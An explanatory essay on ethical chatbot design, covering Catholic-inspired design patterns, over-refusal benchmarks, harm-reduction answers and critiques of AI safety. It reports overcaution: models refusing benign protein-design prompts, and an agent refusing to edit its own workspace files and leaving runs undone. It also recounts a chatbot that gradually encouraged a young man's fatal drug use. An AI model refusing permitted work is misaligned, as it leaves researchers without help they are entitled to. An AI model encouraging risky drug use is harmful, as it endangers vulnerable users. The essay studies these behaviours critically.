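Anti-Anthropomorphic AI would change how the chatbot presents itself. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) lists the cues that lead people to treat software as human, including the word "I", phrases such as "I understand", claims to feelings, names, voices and emojis. A housing charity's eviction chatbot that now tells tenants "I understand how stressful this is" could instead give them the deadline and an adviser's phone number. Levis Scheirer had described an early version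 of the pattern, called "AI are not people", as a way to resist the idea that software can be a romantic partner or close confidant. One participant also expected better advice, because current chatbots can be "a little bit too fawning".

Power in the Parameters would let users control settings that companies usually choose for them. One is temperature, which controls how predictable the model's wording is. A model gives every possible next word a score, and the chance of each word is proportional to e^(score ÷ temperature). Suppose only two words are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. The model picks the higher-scoring word 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. A lawyer might want a lower temperature and a poet a higher one. The pattern fits the principle of subsidiarity because it moves a decision from the company down to the user.

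Cross-Lingual Consistency addresses a familiar quality-of-service harm. If the eviction chatbot gives the right court deadline in English but the wrong one in Spanish, Spanish-speaking tenants could lose their homes. Participants thought the pattern could also make answers more accurate overall and let people use whichever language they express themselves in best.

Careful Context would shrink the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Participants expected this to save time and electricity, and one thought a tighter limit would force users to define their problems better. In the standard LLM design, the work of comparing pieces of text with one another roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length. But a cap on length saves nothing on short questions, and most of the saving disappears if a user feeds in a long contract piece by piece. In her interview,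 Levis Scheirer argued more broadly for small models trained for particular problems. Such models do generally need much less energy, though she was mistaken that LLMs match every query against the entire internet.

### What the participants objected to

Participants worried that Rights Reinforcement would block legitimate work. One pointed out that a police investigator may need to ask about the same dark subjects that a chatbot would discourage in someone at risk. This is a serious practical problem for Lad and colleagues' favourite candidate for further development, because the model has to judge who is asking, usually from the text alone. Participants also worried that fixed length limits could hinder people who need to work with long documents.

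Participants raised cultural bias most sharply when discussing Cross-Lingual Consistency. One said that if developers use English data to improve answers in other languages, users elsewhere may find American assumptions in answers written in their own language. The objection is stronger for some questions than others. The safe dose of a painkiller should be the same in Hindi and English, but advice on whether an elderly parent should move in with the family probably should not. A developer could aim for consistency on matters of fact and allow differences elsewhere, but the model would have to tell the two apart. Another participant wanted a human expert or translator to check text for medical and legal uses, where exact wording matters.

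Some participants expected users to bypass the safeguards. More control over settings could make jailbreaks easier, which puts Power in the Parameters in conflict with Rights Reinforcement. A company could limit this conflict by offering only settings that don't affect the guardrails. Participants also doubted that Anti-Anthropomorphic AI would work, because people tend to see human qualities in machines however they are designed. One suggested that it might backfire, since users may trust an answer more when they know it comes from a computer. However, Monti and colleagues (2026) cite research in which people judged information from LLMs more accurate and less risky when it came with human-like cues, so removing the cues might reduce misplaced trust.

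The remaining objections concerned performance and feasibility. A small context window could mean more prompts for the same job, and more invented answers as a conversation approaches the limit. Participants weren't sure whether all the patterns were technically possible or how much computing time they would take. One feared that a change a company believed was ethical might make answers less truthful. The doubts about feasibility are a problem because a design pattern normally records a solution that has already worked somewhere. Lad and colleagues attributed this problem to LLMs being new. They also found that LLM products look much alike, usually a chat window, which gave them less variety to learn from than they had with social media.

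Lad and colleagues conclude from these hopes and worries that smaller, specialised models would be better than general-purpose ones. This would ease several of the objections. A model built for police work would not need to infer whether its user was an investigator, and one for tenants could use the law and languages of a single city. But the participants had not compared a specialised model with a general one, and a small charity may be unable to pay for its own.

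### How much weight the ratings can bear

Lad and colleagues call their 13 participants a small pilot group. Twelve were men and nine were students. Eleven were Catholic and two were Protestant. The researchers, who are Catholic themselves, recruited them by word of mouth and through university channels. The participants' objections are still useful, since one good objection is enough to expose a problem. But their scores are a poor guide to what LLM users in general would think, so Lad and colleagues go too far when they infer that LLM users value some implementation of ethics even if it is imperfect.

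The ranking is also fragile. Rights Reinforcement had only three more positive answers than Anti-Anthropomorphic AI. If one participant's answer on Careful Context had been positive instead of mixed, its score would have risen from 0.46 to 0.54.

Participants judged written descriptions and never used a chatbot built to match them. The researchers had removed the trade-offs and the virtues from the descriptions to avoid influencing the answers. This was sensible, but it left participants to imagine the drawbacks. Almost anyone will approve of a chatbot that protects people's rights, but they may feel differently after it has repeatedly refused to help them.

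It is also unclear how much the ethical tradition contributed. A designer could have reached at least three of the five patterns from an ordinary list of harms: Cross-Lingual Consistency from unequal quality of service, Rights Reinforcement from dangerous advice, and Careful Context from environmental damage. Power in the Parameters is the least likely to have come from such a list, because it offers users a good they lack and does little to prevent harm. Nobody appears to have run a fair test, which would give one group of designers the Catholic principles and another a list of harms, and have judges compare the results without knowing which group produced them.

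### Whose values, and who decides what they mean

One participant in the chatbot study remarked that "my set of ethics might be different from someone else's". This problem is larger for chatbots than for a new social network, which people can choose not to join, because a few general-purpose models serve people of every religion and none, most of whom never agreed to a Catholic account of the good life. Conwill and colleagues have some evidence that the principles appeal more widely. An atheist and an agnostic in the social media study both said the principles fitted their own values, though one would put less weight on the nuclear family. However, two sympathetic Americans are a very small sample, and the chatbot study included no one from outside Christianity.

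People who accept the same principles may disagree about which designs embody them. In *The Challenges of Bringing Religious and Philosophical Values Into Design*, Conwill, Levis and colleagues (2025) asked 24 technology experts which of the six principles each of the seven social media designs upheld, then compared the experts' answers with their own. The experts had a handout with definitions and everyday examples. None was an expert in Catholic Social Teaching, but their familiarity with it ranged from never having heard of it to knowing it very well.

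Participants often disagreed with the researchers about which principles a design reflected. The researchers had matched the design Chats Over Feeds with human dignity, the option for the poor and care of creation. Of the 24 participants, 15 left out dignity, 21 left out creation and 23 left out the poor, while 22 named family and community, which the researchers had not. Across all seven designs, the published counts show that participants disagreed with the researchers on 420 of 1,008 judgments, or 42%. Someone who named no principles would have disagreed on 40%. The participants did slightly better than this comparison suggests, since they named 37% of the principles the researchers intended and 27% of the others. Greater familiarity with the doctrine made no clear difference.

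Conwill and colleagues think the participants were probably wrong, and recommend that designers work with experts in the values concerned. They may be right about some designs, but the study cannot show whose reading is better because it treated the researchers' own reading as correct. The participants agreed with one another fairly often, and the researchers concede that the principles most of them added were reasonable. A design that favours conversations between people, for example, seems to support family and community. Conwill and colleagues recommend repeating the study with experts in Catholic Social Teaching, who could label the same designs without seeing the original answers. If those experts disagreed among themselves, adding one to the design team would do very little to settle which principles a design supports.

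These results also weaken the conclusion in *Design Patterns for the Common Good* that the patterns mostly embodied the intended virtues. Conwill and colleagues had sorted participants' comments into themes and decided themselves which principles each theme served. For example, eight participants said, in effect, that Chats Over Feeds would not exploit people. The researchers had linked that theme to care of God's creation, so the pattern gained eight points for that principle. When participants in the companion study could name the principle directly, only three of 24 chose it for that design. The two papers list participants with the same backgrounds in the same order, so they probably report on the same people.

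Conwill and colleagues acknowledge that turning virtues into features is subjective, and that Catholics in the United States, Latin America and Africa may live out the same doctrine differently. They present their patterns as a first attempt for others to criticise and revise, and hope that people will repeat the process with other traditions. Some students already do something similar in the University of Notre Dame's *Group Project 03*, a computing assignment in which they choose three virtues, examine four AI systems and write two patterns of their own. Anyone can use the method, but it doesn't help when two groups choose different virtues and arrive at opposite designs.

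### Why neutrality is not on offer

The best reply to the charge of imposing values is that no designer can avoid it. Levis Scheirer cites the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that artefacts have politics, meaning that the way people build a technology encourages some values over others. A chatbot that says "I missed you" reflects a view of companionship, and so does one that says it is a program. The company that chose the first wording probably consulted its engagement figures, and users had no more say in that choice than they would have had in one based on Catholic teaching. Designers who name their tradition at least allow critics to argue with them.

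This reply rebuts the claim that current chatbots are neutral, but it doesn't show that designers should draw on Catholic Social Teaching in particular, or that all ways of building in values are equally intrusive. Users could switch off a plain, impersonal style if the product allowed it, but a guardrail can't protect anyone unless it is harder to remove. Designers can therefore leave more of the contested choices to users and set fixed rules only where people of different outlooks agree.

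Human-like chatbots may be one such matter, because secular writers have reached a similar conclusion by other routes. Bhat and Long, of Northwestern University, start from accuracy. They argue that chatbots spread "affective misinformation" when simulated typing, an affirming tone or remembered details make them seem to understand people. They examined the designs of leading chatbots and proposed five principles, including patterns that counteract the human-like impression. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, start from dignity, as Lad and colleagues do, but without a religious premise. In their view, dignity depends on relations between beings who can respect one another and hold one another accountable. A chatbot can do neither, so people who treat it as a moral agent may fail to respect themselves.

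The three arguments support much the same change for different reasons, and the reasons matter in hard cases. If an adult knows that a companion chatbot is software and still enjoys its affectionate tone, Bhat and Long's objection is much weaker, since the user has no false belief to correct. Van der Rijt and colleagues could still object that the user is acting beneath their own dignity, and a Catholic designer could object that the chatbot may be taking the place of family and friends. A product team that wanted broad support could more easily defend a clear reminder that the chatbot is a machine than a ban on all affectionate language.

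Other religious traditions emphasise different things. Jessica Hammer and Samantha Reig propose basing the design of online speech on Jewish ideas of obligation rather than on individual rights, the focus of most debate. This approach might lead chatbot designers to consider people outside the conversation, such as a neighbour when a user asks for help writing an angry post about them. Beverley McGuire studied two self-tracking apps based on Buddhist principles and found that they helped users develop emotional and ethical awareness. These apps are very different from chatbots, but they are software that people can use.

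Some AI companies apply a version of this approach to the model's conduct. In constitutional AI, a training method, developers write down principles and a model uses them to judge answers, which replaces much of the human feedback. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) compared a list of specific rules with a single instruction to do what is best for humanity. The general instruction worked surprisingly well on large models, though detailed rules still gave finer control over particular harms. So a broad ideal can shape a model's behaviour to some extent without a designer spelling out every feature. But when a developer writes only "best for humanity", what that means to the model depends on its training, and it is harder to tell whose values the model has learned than it is with a written pattern.

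A virtuous model would not necessarily make its users more virtuous. Catholic scholars discussed this at a conference in Rome in March 2026, which *Can AI be a tool for virtue?* (Mares, 2026) covered for the Catholic news service OSV News. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, claims to be building a virtuous AI. One priest, Father Gové, doubted that its efforts made Claude a tool for virtue, but hoped they made it a safer tool. The philosopher Angela Knobel warned that companies design chatbots, like video games and TikTok, to make people want more of the same. If she is right, a chatbot could be honest and considerate in every reply and still encourage the habit that Conwill and colleagues' designer saw in autoplay.

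## The charge of over-caution, and harm reduction as public health means it

In the Notre Dame chatbot study, participants approved most of guardrails against harmful answers but feared that these would block legitimate work. Other critics of RAI think this is already happening on a large scale. They complain that safeguards block reasonable requests, slow useful technology and impose one political outlook on everyone who uses AI. Public-health workers object to refusals because they have long experience of people who take the risk anyway.

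### Delay as a cause of death

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) makes the most extreme case against slowing AI down. He expects AI to save lives by finding cures and by preventing car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He argues that any slowdown will therefore lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented if it had not been blocked "a form of murder". According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), his enemies include tech ethics, risk management, and trust and safety, the usual name for teams that deal with harmful content.

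The rhetoric contains a serious argument that companies and regulators may worry too much about deaths that products cause and too little about deaths that delay causes. This may happen because a patient whom a chatbot misleads can be identified and might sue, while nobody can identify the patients who died because a treatment arrived two years late. Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of its value, which would mean that the public bears most of the loss from delay.

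The same reasoning also counts against haste. If delaying a cure is a form of murder, so is releasing a product that gives fatal advice, and the public suffers most of the harm in both cases. Gary Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, replies that an optimist works to recognise and address risks and doesn't treat the people who point them out as the enemy. Axios notes that Andreessen's firm has a written code of ethics, and that he served on the board of Meta, which employs a large trust and safety workforce.

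Andreessen trusts markets to correct sellers who displease buyers. That should work fairly well against over-caution, because a user notices a refusal at once and can try another chatbot. It works less well when people enjoy a product that is harming them, or when the harm falls on someone else.

### The complaint about politics

Andreessen also regards safeguards as political. In a December 2022 tweet, reproduced in Global Nerdy's *Marc Andreessen's bad AI take*, he equated AI regulation, ethics and safety with censorship. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order based on a related complaint. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements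 of white people but made them for other groups. In the third, a model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

The order requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality rule partly by disclosing its system instructions, specifications or test results. A vendor that breaks the contract and doesn't correct the fault pays the cost of removing the model. The order covers only government purchases and allows exceptions for national security systems.

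Defenders of RAI have no good reason to dismiss the first example, because a historically inaccurate picture of a Viking is a failure of reliability, one of the field's own principles, whatever the model's designers hoped to achieve. But the order's two principles can conflict. The order counts unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) concepts when developers build them into a model. If a federal employee asks whether employers discriminate by race, a truthful answer would summarise the evidence, but a nervous vendor might prefer its model to say very little. Axios (2025) objected more broadly that companies must now weigh content decisions against the administration's wishes, because the government is the technology industry's biggest buyer.

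Governments are also a plausible source of political bias. Pan and Xu found that models from China refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese much more often than models from elsewhere. Researchers can test the order's second example fairly easily by sending a model the same request many times and changing only the group mentioned. The most careful recent study of over-refusal applies this method to biology.

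### How researchers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses legitimate or harmless requests. Researchers measure it by sending a model requests that a sensible expert would answer and counting the refusals. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, describe two earlier tests. XSTest used 250 safe prompts with alarming wording, like a question about how to kill a stuck computer program. OR-Bench used 80,000 prompts and found that, across 32 models, safer models tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

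We learn little from counting refusals alone, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in each set share a task but differ in target. The benign prompt might ask for a molecule that binds to an ordinary human protein, the borderline prompt for one that binds to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use prompt for one that binds to a bacterial toxin. "Dual-use" means that the knowledge could serve research or harm. In May 2026 the team sent each prompt five times to 19 models, and other LLMs classified the replies. Another 15 prompts openly asked for help with something harmful, which any well-designed model should refuse.

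The study measures how well a model separates the levels of risk with a statistic called Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model that refused every dual-use prompt and no benign ones would score 1. The table shows seven of the 19 models.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Openly harmful refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 |
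| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.005 |

Six of the 19 models refused at least 32% of the benign prompts, and the other 13 refused 6% or fewer. Meyer (2023) responded to Andreessen in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* by asking who actually wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. These results suggest that refusals can slow this work even if nobody wants them to. A researcher who links several steps of protein design through an LLM loses the whole run if the model refuses one of them.

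Weidener and colleagues treat refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, which is debatable. Their dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context, and a molecule that binds to a toxin might be the start of an antidote. Gemini has a poor J because it helped with most of these prompts, but it refused 96% of the openly harmful prompts and very few of the benign ones. Someone who thinks toxin research deserves help would rank Gemini near the top. Gemini and Grok also refused openly harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones, so the trade-off in OR-Bench isn't fixed.

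The figures describe the responses customers received, which may differ from what the underlying model would have done. Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8% cited safety policy, which suggests an automatic filter. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of benign prompts more than doubled, while refusals of dual-use prompts had already reached 100%. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the stricter version did not improve detection. However, their prompts included no disguised harmful requests, which a stricter filter might catch. The study covers only one field, and developers have released newer models since.

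Whether a strict filter is justified depends on how rare malicious users are and how much damage they could do. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 biology requests are malicious. A filter that stops all ten and a third of the rest blocks about 33,000 legitimate requests. That might be justified if it prevents an epidemic, but it would be absurd if the malicious users can get the same answers from a model that refuses almost nothing.

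Over-refusal also affects agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of agents on research tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook its own workspace files for suspicious third-party code and refused to edit them, leaving those runs with no work done.

### Meeting people where they are

Public-health workers have a different reason to distrust refusals. Harm reduction grew mainly out of efforts to limit the damage from drug use, such as the spread of HIV among people who inject. A needle exchange reaches many of these people who would never go to a clinic that demands abstinence first.

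*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) sets out the principles of harm reduction. Practitioners "meet people where they are", which means treating them without judgment and involving them in planning. They concentrate on the worst harms instead of symbolic gestures, and weigh what a measure prevents against its drawbacks. They also accept small goals, such as a safer injection, as steps towards larger ones.

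Moëll and Sand Aronsson apply these principles to the use of LLMs in medicine. Patients and doctors will consult chatbots whatever the rules are, and a ban would lead them to do so in secret. They propose that patients learn to check medical claims, that clinicians review every output before it affects care, and that hospitals set stricter rules for riskier uses. A doctor may let an approved system draft a routine referral letter, then correct and sign it. Asking a chatbot about a drug interaction is riskier, because a reassuring answer may lead the doctor to skip the proper database. Doctors should not paste a patient's unusual details into a public chatbot at all.

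One of their hypothetical cases exposes a weakness in the advice. A rushed junior doctor skims an LLM-written discharge summary and misses that it lists a discontinued drug as current, and the patient returns to hospital. The advice is to read more carefully, but the doctor used the LLM because there was no time. A needle exchange requires much less of people, since a clean needle protects them without extra vigilance.

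### Three answers to one question

Moëll and Sand Aronsson treat the chatbot as the risky thing that people will use anyway. When someone asks a chatbot about drugs, its role becomes more like the clinic's. Suppose a person feels sick after taking kratom, a plant-based drug that acts partly like an opioid, and asks whether the sedative Xanax would help.

A refusal that only suggests seeing a doctor would teach the person nothing about the danger, and they might take the Xanax. A full answer would supply an amount and a schedule, and following them could be fatal. A risk-lowering answer would leave out amounts and lecturing. It would tell the person not to take Xanax, because the two drugs together can slow or stop breathing, and alcohol adds to the danger. It would explain that the sickness may itself be a warning sign, give the number for poison control, and advise calling an ambulance at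 once if breathing slows or the person becomes hard to wake. It would also acknowledge that software cannot examine anyone.

The risk-lowering answer still refuses part of the request, but it adds the information that someone at risk most needs. Giving a warning followed by an amount is not a compromise between refusing and informing, because the reader may assume that the amount already allows for the danger.

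Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* recounts the chats of Sam Nelson, a Californian who at 18 asked ChatGPT about kratom because, he wrote, he wanted to avoid an overdose. The chatbot refused to answer. Over the next 18 months he returned for help with homework, computer problems and anxiety, and he asked more questions about drugs. The chatbot gradually began giving him specific advice, and at one point it openly encouraged him. He died in May 2025 from a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom that he had discussed with ChatGPT hours before. Neither stricter nor looser rules alone would have fixed the problem, because the chatbot withheld help when he asked about safety and later encouraged the risk.

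American pharmacy law offers a more exact model of what a service that lowers risk owes people. Courts have gradually stopped treating pharmacists as clerks who hand over whatever a doctor prescribes. The last column applies each duty to a chatbot.

| Case | What went wrong | The pharmacist's duty | A chatbot's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986) | A prescription gave no maximum dose | Query inadequate instructions | Ask for missing facts before advising |
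| *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994) | A patient refilled dangerous drugs too quickly | Notice the pattern and stop | Notice rising risk during a conversation |
| *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002) | The shop's records showed an allergy, but nobody warned the patient | Warn on information already held | Warn when a user mentions two drugs that clash |
| *Cottam v. CVS* (2002) | A shortened warning left out a serious side effect | Make any warning complete | Never soften a warning with tips on use |

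Product liability law will determine whether courts hold AI companies to similar duties, but designers can already use the list. It avoids both blanket refusal and blanket compliance, because a pharmacist can reject one dangerous prescription and go on serving the patient. The hardest duty to transfer to a chatbot is noticing a pattern. A chatbot can do this over months only if it stores what people told it, and many people who use drugs turn to software because they don't want a record. Limiting the duty to a single conversation would protect their privacy, but the chatbot would then miss a decline as slow as Nelson's.

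### Tools designed with people who use drugs

*Positioning AI Tools to Support Online Harm Reduction Practice* (Wang, Jacques and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with academics, harm-reduction practitioners and a moderator of an online community. Participants thought LLMs could answer quickly, in many languages and with less stigma than some existing services. They also worried that LLMs could miss context and that the limits on what a model should say were unclear. Wang and colleagues want experts and people who use drugs to design such systems together.

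Drugbot, a British chatbot from the charity Cranstoun and the health company Substancy, has gone some way towards this. At first, only professionals could use it, while harm-reduction workers helped to shape its answers. A public version followed in December 2023 with an anonymous feedback channel, and users' requests led to a tool for finding local services. Drugbot avoids questions about buying or making drugs, and it directs people to human help if they mention signs of overdose, wounds or injecting for the first time. This account comes from the developers, as reported in Filter, and includes no figures on users' health.

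Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs told the magazine that such tools need human supervision and the involvement of people who use drugs at every stage. In a 2024 study that supports her view, clinicians often rated AI answers to questions from recovery forums as warm and high-quality. But some answers recommended withdrawing from a drug at home when this required medical supervision, and a warm tone can make that mistake harder to notice.

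### Judging the answer instead of the request

General-purpose chatbots also need training that teaches them to give risk-lowering answers. Developers have usually trained them to either answer a request or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how badly this can work. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutral, technical question about setting off a firework compound from a distance, but refused a more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information.

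Their alternative, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, judges what the model writes. The model first learns from examples to choose among three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, or a refusal with a reason and a safer suggestion. It then practises on many prompts, and other models score each reply for helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1:

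reward = helpfulness × safety

The question about Xanax can serve as an example, with invented scores. A reply that gives an amount might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its combined score is 0. A bare refusal scores perhaps 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives 0.1. A reply that lowers the risk might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives 0.7, so training favours it. Helpfulness here includes serving the user's well-being when the model can't grant the request. If a user states a harmful aim outright, the policy still calls for a refusal.

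The formula allows some trade-off between safety and helpfulness. A slightly unsafe reply that scores 0.8 for safety and 1 for helpfulness would get 0.8 overall, more than the fully safe reply. How often this matters depends on how strictly the safety grader marks borderline replies.

OpenAI compared two otherwise matched models, one trained to refuse and one trained on safe completions. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the matched safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity, and about as safe on the rest. Outside reviewers then judged replies to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy.

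| Comparison | Training | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Matched models | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

Reviewers called the remaining replies equally helpful. Unsafe replies also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

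The matched comparison is good evidence that the training method does what it was designed to do. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4, but partly because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice 2. The method did not end over-refusal. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, refused more than half of the benign biology prompts in *RefusalBench*, though a separate filter may have caused this. Yuan and colleagues also graded only text and did not track what users did next.

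Safe completion is compatible with public-health harm reduction but does not guarantee it. A company whose policy forbade all discussion of illegal drugs could use the same training to produce polite refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead proposes keeping the refusal while steering the reply towards an explanation and a constructive alternative.

### When the refusal itself may hurt

How a chatbot refuses may matter most to people in distress. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) suggest that a sudden refusal can itself cause harm, which they call "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They describe a user who felt complete empathy from a chatbot until a safety warning cut in, leaving the user isolated and helpless. They compare this to a therapist dropping a client without notice. A user cut off this way may feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to seek help elsewhere. Even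 a rare effect could involve many people, since they cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users, or about a million out of 700 million, show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

They propose spreading the refusal over several stages. The chatbot explains its limits before any crisis. When a risky subject comes up, it acknowledges the feeling, says plainly that a safety rule applies, and makes clear that the user has done nothing wrong. It then offers choices, such as a breathing exercise, a message to a trusted friend or a call to a helpline, and checks that the plan suits the user.

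Ni and Yang acknowledge that their proposal has no trial evidence behind it. They call for randomised trials, partly because a gentle ending could prolong a dangerous conversation. Ni also founded a company that works on AI and mental health. Some of their suggested wording, such as "I can hear how strong this feels", may strengthen the bond that made the refusal painful. The Notre Dame designers wanted chatbots to sound less human for much the same reason. A version that kept the plain explanation and the choices but dropped the claims to hear and feel would be worth testing against the original.

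### How far the comparison with clean needles holds

Decades of research have linked needle exchanges to less disease and death, with no increase in the number of people taking up drugs. Supporters of chatbots designed to lower risk argue that information will work the same way. The comparison is strongest when someone has already taken a drug and asks about a danger, because refusing to answer cannot undo the decision and a warning might save their life.

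The argument for harm reduction is weaker for someone who is only curious. People come to a needle exchange because they already inject, while a general chatbot answers anyone, including a teenager who has never tried a drug and has no reason to mention it. A friendly, detailed reply could make drug use seem normal. Nobody has shown how often this happens, or where people go when a chatbot refuses them, so the fears of recruiting new users and of driving existing ones to worse sources both rest mostly on inference. Drugbot's extra care with first-time injecting is sensible, but it depends on users saying it is their first time.

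An LLM is also less reliable than a sealed needle, which is sterile every time. Even an LLM that gives most people sound warnings will give some people bad advice in the same confident tone.

The financial incentives also differ. A needle exchange earns nothing when a visitor injects more often, but a company that sells a general chatbot usually gains when people return to it, whether for homework or for companionship on a bad night. Trials of companion-like chatbots can measure how repeated use affects people. Cranstoun's Paige Hoe describes Drugbot as "the doorway, not the destination". A charity can count it as a success when someone leaves the software for a clinic, but a company that depends on frequent use loses some of that use.

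## The view that redesigning AI distracts from who controls it

A company that earns more when people keep chatting can adopt a safer chatbot design one year and drop it the next, and its users have no say in either decision. Some critics therefore think that researchers who improve chatbots are working on the wrong problem. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest statement of this view. Janet Vertesi presented the paper at the FAccT conference in June 2026, to many of the people whose work it criticises. Her co-author danah boyd was blunter in a blog post, *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)* (2026): "we won't create accountability by futzing with the technical affordances" (a product's features).

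### The Project of AI

Vertesi and colleagues use "the Project of AI" to mean the effort by financiers and technology companies to build wealth and influence around AI. Chatbots are the visible part of this effort, which also includes chips, data centres, energy supplies, data workers in other countries, and deals in which the same companies invest in, supply and compete with one another.

The paper's account of power comes largely from the communication scholar Manuel Castells, who studied Rupert Murdoch's media empire. Castells holds that the most powerful people in an information society are those who can make and rearrange the networks that carry money, information and influence. For example, a start-up might take customers from Microsoft's chatbot but still pay Microsoft, Amazon or Google for the computers it runs on. Replacing one chief executive or restricting one product may also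 change little, because the other companies and investors in a network can move money, data or work elsewhere.

Vertesi and colleagues use "decoy" to mean a debate or activity that seems to hold the industry to account but draws attention away from its growing power. They compare decoys to a magician's misdirection and to the lures hunters use to draw prey into a trap. With the hunting comparison, they make the stronger claim that critics who pursue a decoy miss what matters and also help the industry, by adding to the sense that AI deserves everyone's attention and money. Companies create some decoys on purpose, but well-meaning critics also create them.

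### Definitions, predictions and jobs

The ontological decoy is the argument over what AI is. The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since people apply it to protein modelling, chess programs and chatbots. Vertesi and colleagues agree that the term's meaning shifts, but think that trying to define it does nothing to redirect the money. They write that in 2023, entrepreneurs, academics and charities had to present their work as contributing to AI, or as criticising it, to win funding.

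This argument is too hasty, because definitions decide whom a law covers. The same paper describes how Facebook escaped media regulation by arguing that it was not a broadcaster, and how Uber's status as a "transportation network company" helped it avoid city rules. Officials with better definitions might have had more control over both companies.

People fall for the inevitability decoy when they treat a future full of AI as settled and discuss only how to shape it. Talk of a race with China encourages this by making public money for data centres seem necessary. Vertesi and colleagues also count participatory design, in which developers consult the people a system will affect, as an example. If a housing charity asks tenants how its eviction chatbot should word its advice, their answers may improve the chatbot. But by taking part, the tenants also lend support to a plan they didn't choose,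 while others decide who gets the contract and the data.

The disruption decoy is the debate over how many jobs AI will replace. While economists and executives argue about the number, companies can blame AI for ordinary cost-cutting or move work to countries with weaker oversight. Vertesi and colleagues think the larger disruption is the concentration of data, chips and data centres in a few hands.

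### Safety as a decoy

"Safety" can mean that a product works reliably and doesn't hurt people, or that a superintelligent machine doesn't destroy humanity. Vertesi and colleagues accuse companies of using whichever meaning suits the audience. They argue that talk of extinction is particularly useful because it presents the companies building the dangerous technology as best placed to control it, and so as deserving more money and trust. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) similarly criticizes the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic for warning of an existential threat as if they were bystanders and someone else should prevent it. He advises readers to treat such warnings as "a misdirection play".

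Vertesi and colleagues also apply the term "safety decoy" to any work, however ordinary, that treats safety as a matter of technical details and contexts of use and leaves out who is gaining power. Most of the chatbot designs discussed so far fit that description, including guardrails, less human-like wording and OpenAI's safe completions. Vertesi and colleagues call chatbot-assisted suicide a reprehensible harm, but argue that even attention to this problem can serve the industry, because a safer chatbot calms the public and gives its maker something to advertise. Safe completion training, for example, made replies both safer and more helpful, and a more helpful product is easier to sell. But a user who receives a life-saving warning benefits whether or not OpenAI does too.

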